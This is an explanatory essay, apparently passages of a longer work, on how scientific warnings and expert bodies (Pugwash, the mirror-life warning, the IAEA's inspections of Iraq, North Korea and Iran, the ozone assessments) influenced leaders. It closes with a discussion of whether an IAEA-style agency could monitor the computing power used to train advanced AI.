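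The idea quickly reached national leaders. Macmillan told the House of Commons that the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they would bring a treaty closer. By December 1962 the Soviet government had offered to accept three on its territory. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, a British minister replied on 19 December that such stations could help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* describes the deadlock over the number of inspections in early 1963, when the Soviet Union would accept three a year and the United States had come down from a demand for 10 to 12 but would not go below seven.

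Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan settled for a partial ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It needed no sealed boxes, because countries could detect the banned explosions from a distance. The best-documented Pugwash proposal of the period therefore addressed underground tests, which the treaty did not cover.

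Pugwash may still have helped by keeping the talks alive or by showing each side that the other was serious. But the proposal was not entirely new, since American negotiators had already suggested using unmanned stations to supplement staffed ones. Leaders also had their own reasons to act, because public fear of fallout had been growing since 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. New Pentagon research had also made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, and Time magazine reported that Kennedy called 16 officials together in mid-1962, before the London conference, to reconsider American policy in light of it. On this evidence, Pugwash did little to produce the 1963 treaty.

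### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The case for Pugwash is stronger on missile defence. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A number of American scientists argued that such a shield could make a country less safe, although most people assumed it could only help. If one side built a shield, the other's cheapest way to overwhelm it would be to build more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. A shield would also work best against the few missiles that survived a surprise attack, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first.

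This reasoning was foreign to Soviet thinking, and American participants spent years pressing it on their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation in 1964 found him deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic later that year. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives much of the credit to a small US–Soviet study group and considers the large conferences too unwieldy to have persuaded the Soviets by themselves. Participants had first suggested the group at the Moscow conference in 1960, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975.

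The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites, too few to protect its whole territory. Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group with a major part in the "radical change" in Moscow's position. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Unarmed Forces*, the main scholarly book on the subject. He used the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

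The archives show that scientists had access to leaders, but there is little direct evidence of what the scientists told them. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes from a conversation during Evangelista's research, records that the archives held less than one might hope. He found a report on 15 years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972 to persuade the government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had good reason to overstate its influence.

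Soviet leaders could also hear the argument from American officials. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, more than three years after the scientists had begun their campaign. The Soviet leadership changed its position over the next few years, but by then it also wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and its own missile defence projects were going badly. If Soviet leaders already thought a national shield would never work, they gave up little by promising not to build one.

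Much depends on how pessimistic they were about the technology, which the surviving records don't show. If they still had hopes for it, they needed a strategic reason to give it up, and the scientists are the people most likely to have persuaded them that there was one. Pugwash seems to have changed some influential Soviet minds and may have tipped the decision. Leaders were already leaning that way, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

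The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) honours Rotblat and Pugwash, who shared that year's Peace Prize, "for their efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms. This wording describes their work rather than its results, though people often cite the prize as proof of influence. The committee's chairman, Francis Sejersted, went further in his *Award ceremony speech*, but said only that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in several treaties, including those of 1963 and 1972.

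Testimony from leaders themselves is rarer. According to the literature review that Karnofsky summarises, Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons. The review names two of his advisers who had attended Pugwash conferences, Georgy Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov. Gorbachev may have overstated the scientists' role out of courtesy to a guest, but the route he described matches the one Pugwash had relied on from the start.

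Pugwash sometimes overstated its influence. In September 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that each superpower keep a small number of missiles while the world disarmed. In a 1964 newsletter, Pugwash said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired him. But Bernard Feld, an American physicist who later ran the US branch's finances, wrote in a letter to the New York Times welcoming Gromyko's speech that a great many Western supporters of arms control had put forward the idea. When an idea is that widespread, it is very hard to show where a minister got it.

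### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in the journal Science about "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody had made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. The group estimated that a complete living mirror cell was at least a decade away.

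Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They explained their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages and asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for work aimed at creating them. They did not ask for a halt to research on mirror-image molecules in general.

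The group had issued no earlier warnings about mirror life, so it had no record on the subject to check. But there were other reasons to take this warning seriously. Several signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves and had given up the idea, so they were warning against their own interest, like the trade association in the earlier example. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, although they all worked from the same limited evidence. No company sold mirror organisms and no army had any, so a government had almost nothing to lose by opposing their creation.

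Scientific bodies responded fairly quickly. In 2025 researchers discussed the warning at a biotechnology meeting at Asilomar in California, and at conferences at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an advisory body, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the danger when it moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight. Some chemists objected that restricting the steps toward a mirror cell could hold back useful medicines, and there was still no agreement on which steps to restrict.

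No president or prime minister seems to have made a public statement on mirror life in the year after the warning. The closest was President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he promised an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. He mentioned reckless experiments and man-made pathogens, but not mirror organisms.

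Leaders' silence may not matter much yet. If the main funders refuse to support the work, the scientists will have most of what they wanted. But a government or a wealthy individual could still fund it.

### A weapons treaty without inspectors or a science panel

The obvious official forum for such a warning is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no verification body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A support unit of about four staff in Geneva organises meetings and collects members' voluntary reports.

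Any member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. This kind of referral comes from a government rather than a technical body, and a permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. The Council voted down Russia's request for an inquiry.

The Biological Weapons Convention also has no standing scientific panel. Its members review new science at occasional conferences, and diplomats with little technical support do much of the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a permanent organisation with inspectors and a scientific advisory board. Mirror life would be an awkward subject even for a good panel, because the biological treaty bans weapons and the scientists were mostly worried about peaceful research. But a panel could still have assessed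 the danger and put it on the agenda of nearly every government.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and its tasks include a mechanism for scientific advice. Members have disagreed over who should sit on the advisory body. One open to experts from every member would look fairer to countries with few biologists, while a small group chosen for expertise could work faster, and negotiators have discussed combinations of the two. They came close to a deal in December 2024 but could not reach the consensus that decisions require. The working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, and its final deadline is the convention's next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

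### What a mandate would add

The mirror-life group could publish as soon as its members agreed, whereas a panel under the convention would probably have had to wait for governments to choose the experts or approve the wording. The six scientists in London in 1962 had the same freedom, and wrote a joint proposal while their governments were stuck in formal talks. Unofficial groups can also be slow. The first Pugwash conference took two years to arrange because its organisers needed participants from both blocs. A purely Western meeting would have been easier to hold but much less useful.

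Unofficial contact between scientists from rival countries was most valuable when they had few other ways to talk. In 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no way to discuss nuclear strategy with each other outside Pugwash. A new unofficial group has less to offer where rival governments and their experts already talk regularly.

It is also unclear whom a group independent of governments represents. A small committee, at first three Britons, an American and a Russian, decided whom Pugwash would invite. During the 1960s the American and Soviet members took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while many of the Japanese wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The Japanese had no vote or procedure for changing that. A body with an official mandate may treat its weaker members no better, but they can at least appeal to its rules.

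Governments also have no obligation to answer an unofficial group. Macmillan and his ministers commented on the sealed boxes because members of Parliament asked them to, and the Soviet government took up the idea because it was useful in the negotiations. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 had fewer such ways to get a response. Any government could read their report, decide that the danger was at least ten years away, and do nothing without explaining why.

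## The International Atomic Energy Agency: authority from inspection

Nuclear technology, unlike biological weapons, has an official inspection body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can send inspectors into a country's nuclear facilities, and its governing Board can report what they find to the UN Security Council. Governments set it up in 1957, about a decade after a much more ambitious plan failed.

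The American financier Bernard Baruch presented that plan to a UN commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The talks ended without agreement, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

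President Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Under the IAEA's Statute, the agency helps its members with civilian nuclear power and research, and they accept checks, called safeguards, that nobody is using the help for military purposes. At first the checks covered little beyond agency projects and whatever a country volunteered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended them to all nuclear material in every member state without nuclear weapons. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have no such duty. They let inspectors into selected facilities under voluntary offers, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

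### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards start with a country's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. Each plant keeps accounts in which the opening stock, plus whatever arrives or is produced, minus whatever leaves or is lost, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and call any gap "material unaccounted for".

A small gap is normal because no measurement is perfect, but in a large plant a small percentage can be a large amount of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether 80 kg is missing. They therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals, similar to the sealed boxes that Pugwash scientists proposed in 1962.

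Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 100 containers of nuclear material, and a government would have to replace ten with dummies to steal enough for a bomb. Testing seven containers gives inspectors a 53% chance of picking at least one dummy, and testing 20 raises it to 90%. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the dust to laboratories, which can identify uranium particles years after the work that produced them.

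The agency decides how much checking is enough by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figures below, from the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, show these quantities and the agency's estimates of how long a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
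| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency uses these figures to plan how often and how closely to inspect so that it can catch a theft of that size in time, which is why it aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. They are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often read them that way. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) corrects this misreading and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and it is already short of money, so its figure is partly a budget decision.

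When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. The most advanced nuclear countries hold 13 of the seats by designation, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The Board can find a country in "non-compliance" by a simple majority of those voting, and the Statute then requires the Board to report the case to the Security Council.

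Neither the Statute nor the treaty defines non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the Board can act without proof of a bomb, which inspectors are unlikely ever to find, if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. Carlson thinks the Board should still have enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and should take any reasonable explanation from the country seriously. This low standard lets the agency raise an alarm early, but it also means that a finding of non-compliance can sound much more serious than the evidence behind it.

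### Authority lost in Iraq and rebuilt in North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material without finding anything wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb, partly in other buildings at the research centre they were visiting. The agency uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept much more intrusive inspections.

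It was a serious miss, although the inspectors had done what governments asked. They had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, but their routine work gave them little chance of discovering that it was incomplete. In 1993 the agency began reforms to fix this, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must also report activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice or less, and take samples there. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with Western governments.

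North Korea tested the agency before the reforms were finished. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. Samples from the plant indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have much more. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection" of both, a power the agency already had but had hardly ever used. The Board backed him. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

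The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. President Clinton's government prepared for a possible military strike while it negotiated. In October 1994 it agreed to supply fuel oil and help provide two reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002 before inspectors had seen the waste sites, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

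Within months, the agency had used traces of material to detect North Korea's false declaration and had turned it into a crisis for President Clinton. But it never got the inspection it had asked for, because Clinton considered it more urgent to stop North Korea from making more plutonium.

### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when President George W. Bush was threatening to invade over its suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA handled the nuclear questions, and a separate UN body under Blix handled the rest. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

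ElBaradei also told the Council that documents that seemed to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger were "not authentic". Bush had told Congress in January that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The United States gave the agency copies of the Niger documents in February, and the agency's staff quickly found mistakes in them. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office about a decade earlier.

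The invasion began less than two weeks later. On 16 March the US vice president, Dick Cheney, had said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, citing the agency's record of missing things in Iraq. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, Darya Dolzikova agrees that the earlier miss had damaged the agency's credibility in Washington. She also blames political interests that favoured an invasion and serious concern about chemical weapons.

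The earlier model of warnings can be used to assess Cheney's argument. The more likely inspectors are to find a secret programme, the more a leader should be reassured when they find nothing. Suppose a leader is 80% sure that such a programme exists. If inspectors would find it nine times out of ten, their failure to do so should lower that belief to about 29%. If they would find it only half the time, the belief should fall only to 67%. The record from the 1980s suggested a poor chance of detection, but the inspectors of 2003 could go almost anywhere, and their predecessors had spent years in the 1990s dismantling the old programme. Their findings deserved much more belief than Cheney gave them. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

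A better reputation probably would not have stopped the war. Bush's case also rested on chemical and biological weapons, which ElBaradei's report did not cover. The inspections had more effect on other leaders. The presidents of France and Russia and the German chancellor argued that the inspections were working and should continue, and the United States and Britain gave up trying to win the Council's approval. The war therefore went ahead without that approval, which, according to Thompson, signals limited aims to foreign governments.

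### Iran, from referral to war

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building nuclear facilities it had not declared. After a three-year investigation, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it voted to report the case to the Security Council. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, imposed sanctions that December, and later tightened them several times.

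A deal in 2015 limited Iran's programme, relaxed the sanctions and gave the agency unusually close access. Its inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump, who thought the limits too weak and too short-lived, took the United States out of the deal in 2018 anyway. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and later enriched uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% normally used in weapons.

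The agency was also investigating uranium particles found at undeclared sites in Iran. In a report of May 2025, its current director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that three of these sites had been part of a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But he also wrote that the agency had "no credible indication" that such a programme was continuing.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is fairly cautious. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported a diplomatic solution, including the US-Iran talks then under way. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site,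 DW reported.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined in before the fighting stopped on 24 June. In September, Grossi described the damage to the agency's work in a document that shares the resolution's title, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. Since the first attack, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant.

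Attempts to restore access failed. Iran and the agency reached an agreement in September 2025, but Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that the agreement had no timetable. Later that month European governments used a clause of the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions. In November the Board passed another resolution, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both wars began while Washington and Tehran were negotiating, as AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* (2026) points out.

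The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) expected little to come of the referral because Russia and China can veto any action. By November inspectors had still seen only Bushehr. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss the inspectors' return while Trump was threatening further attacks. The agency did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant near Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

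The largest unknown is what remains of Iran's most enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, the agency estimated the stock at 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%. It contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the material is still at one site but cannot verify this. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. The complaint is less convincing from the United States than from the three European governments, because American bombing helped to end the inspections.

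The bombing also gave Iran its main argument for keeping inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

### What leaders do with a finding

By 2022 the Board had reported six countries to the Security Council. The years in the table are Carlson's.

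| Country | Year | What the Council did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned Iraq and demanded full disclosure |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had itself revealed the old regime's experiments |
| North Korea | 1993 | Asked it to cooperate; imposed sanctions only after the 2006 bomb test |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran | 2006 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
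| Syria | 2011 | Nothing; Russia and China opposed action |

A referral reliably puts a country on the Council's agenda, but only Iran's 2006 referral led to new sanctions within a year. The five permanent members all wanted to restrain Iran at the time. They did not agree about Syria, or about Iran 20 years later, and better evidence from the inspectors probably would not have changed that.

Leaders can also use a finding to support actions the agency never recommended. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in an "unjust war of aggression". *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme.

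The resolution is unlikely to have caused the attack. Israel could not have prepared such a large operation overnight, it cited its own intelligence as the reason, and Trump's 60-day deadline for a deal had just run out. The finding may still have made the strikes easier to defend abroad. After the bombing had started, Grossi tried to keep the finding from being used that way. He told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, as Rudaw reported, and that military action was a political decision unrelated to its reports, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

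Israeli officials accused the agency of the opposite bias in 2023, saying it had given in to Iran by closing two inquiries. Grossi replied that the agency was "neutral" and "technical" and never lowered its standards (Al-Monitor, 2023). Complaints from both sides do not prove him right, since an institution can make mistakes in both directions.

Dolzikova's defence is more convincing because it separates the agency's staff from its Board. The Board consists of governments and makes political decisions. She grants that Iran's complaint about the Board may have some merit, because four Western governments proposed the June 2025 resolution, it passed on a split vote, and an earlier Board resolution had requested the report behind it. The staff are barred from taking instructions from any government, and they have raised concerns about Iran under several directors general. She admits that member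 states supply the staff and pay for their work, and she has criticised Grossi for being too outspoken. But nobody has shown that politics changed the agency's measurements.

### An atomic agency for AI

People worried about advanced AI often propose a similar agency for it, and by 2026 the idea of an international AI institution had reached national leaders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites the IAEA as a precedent for a body that would set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether countries follow them. It also discusses controls on AI inputs such as computing power.

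Computing power is the most promising thing for inspectors to count. Training a frontier AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An agency could keep accounts of these chips, much as the IAEA does for uranium, and check a random sample.

It could even define a significant quantity. Suppose governments worried about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days, so inspectors would need to check a site of that size at least monthly.

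But the threshold would become outdated. The IAEA has used the same uranium figures since 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If all of that decline came from better methods, after two years 10,000 chips could do the same job in a month, and after four years 1,000 could. Inspectors would have to watch far more sites or accept that they were missing some.

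Inspectors would also learn less from finding chips than from finding uranium. The same data centre can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so they would need to see what the chips were doing, and companies would fear for their trade secrets. The IAEA has had trouble over confidential information too. In May 2025 two of its inspectors mistakenly took some pages about Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency returned them and said the mistake had not endangered the plant's security, but Iran barred both inspectors. Once a model exists, anyone who obtains the file can copy it without removing the original, so the copying would not leave a gap in the accounts as a bomb-maker's theft of 8 kg of plutonium would.

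Access would be harder still. The IAEA's strongest powers apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while nuclear-armed countries decide which of their facilities to open. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes. An AI agency that copied the nuclear rules would therefore inspect the countries with the least advanced AI most closely. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they think rivals could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

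The founding bargain does not transfer easily to AI either. In 1957 many countries wanted reactors and could not build them alone, so they accepted some inspection in exchange for help. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access to frontier AI could be a similar incentive. That might attract countries without AI companies of their own, but it offers little to the United States or China, and free downloadable models make the offer less valuable to everyone else.

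The division of labour does carry over. Technical staff could report what they had measured, and a board of governments could decide how to respond, so that a policy dispute need not discredit the measurements. The two leading countries would still need a reason to let the agency in. The Baruch Plan failed on a similar problem, because the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its advantage, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while it was behind.

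## The ozone assessments: expert panels tied to a treaty

Ozone scientists depend less on governments' cooperation than the IAEA's inspectors, who need a government's consent to see most of what they check. The gases that damage the ozone layer spread through the whole atmosphere, so an instrument in one country can detect what a factory in another has released. Three expert panels report on these gases to the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls the protocol one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified.

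Ozone in the stratosphere, a layer high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The main threat to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction and can then repeat the process, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. A seasonal ring of wind traps very cold air there, and clouds form in it, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

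### Each government with its own science

Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, saw no need to hurry.

Each side could cite experts, and a government that wanted to wait could choose the report or the year's estimate that best supported delay. The US National Academy of Sciences treated the danger as serious in 1976, while a British government report of the same year stressed the uncertainties. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss of ozone also kept changing as laboratories remeasured the chemical reactions. It was about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

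Robert Watson, a British chemist who managed ozone research at NASA, set out to replace the competing reports with a single one. NASA and WMO led the work, with other sponsors that included the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries wrote three volumes, dated 1985 and published early the next year. They found that the danger depended heavily on whether CFC emissions, which had begun to grow again, kept growing. Little of this was new to specialists, but American and European negotiators now had the same document, with their own scientists among its contributors. That made it much harder for either side to dismiss the science as foreign.

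### The hole, the treaty and DuPont

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but restricted no chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Scientists had been right that ozone was in danger, but their models had projected a slow loss over many decades, and no assessment had predicted such a sharp drop.

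This "ozone hole" is a famous example of a focusing event, but its part in the treaty is unclear. When the negotiators met, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle had caused it. The strongest evidence for chlorine came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and the first results came out about two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning. But it had certainly alarmed the public, and the delegates also read the news, so it may still have influenced them.

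The Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave developing countries ten more years. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to do so.

Six months later, on 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group again led by Watson, announced its results. More than 100 scientists had rechecked the records from satellites and ground stations. After allowing for natural cycles, they found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most Americans and Europeans live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969. They also concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

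The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March its chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Little else changed in those three weeks, so this reversal is probably the clearest evidence in the ozone story of an assessment's influence. One of DuPont's own scientists had sat on the panel, so the company heard the findings from someone it trusted. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was already working on substitutes. A company that depended on CFCs might have disputed more of the findings.

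### Reagan's decision and Thatcher's conference

President Reagan disliked regulation, and in early 1987 his officials disagreed sharply about the treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts. Officials in several other departments thought the American negotiators had gone too far. In May, the press reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Hodel disputed the account, but the ridicule hurt his side.

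A study by the president's own Council of Economic Advisers did more to settle the argument. It found that the health benefits of controls would far exceed their cost, even on cautious assumptions. In June Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA on almost every point. By then others had built on the assessment. The EPA had used ozone forecasts to estimate future cancers, economists had put a value on avoiding them, and officials had drawn up a list of options. Reagan therefore had a choice to make that month, which drew his attention to the science in a way that a three-volume report could not have done by itself. Only circumstantial evidence links his decision to the skin cancer that doctors had removed from his nose in 1985, although people sometimes cite the cancer as the reason.

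Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had studied chemistry and could follow the science better than most leaders, but her government resisted deep cuts until after the treaty was signed. Her public position changed in 1988, after the Trends Panel had reported and while the British producer ICI was preparing to sell substitutes. In March 1989 she hosted a London conference of more than 120 countries, many of which had not joined the Protocol. Just before it opened, the European Community's environment ministers agreed to stop CFC use by the end of the century.

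Thatcher had the power to convene such a meeting, which Watson's scientists lacked. The conference drew everyone's attention to the question of money, and China and India objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The next year, governments agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000 and set up the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs.

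### A report every four years

Article 6 of the Protocol, quoted in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), requires governments to assess the controls at least every four years "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information", and to convene panels of experts beforehand. One panel covers atmospheric science, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and a third covers technology and economics. Article 6 does not oblige governments to tighten the controls, but they can't easily avoid discussing the panels' findings.

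Governments choose many of the questions that scientists answer in the ozone assessments. For the 2022 report, governments asked what would happen to ozone if someone tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote and reviewed the assessment, and the drafts drew more than 3,500 review comments. In July 2022, 74 authors, reviewers and invited experts met in Geneva and went through the executive summary line by line. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates take part in that step.

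The treaty makes the findings easier to act on by letting governments speed up cuts in a chemical it already covers without a new round of ratification. Such a change, called an "adjustment", binds every member. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. In the treaty's early years, governments quickly moved up the CFC deadline for richer countries.

| Assessment | Decision that followed | Deadline for CFCs in richer countries |
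| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1999 |
| 1989 | London, 1990 | End by 2000 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 |

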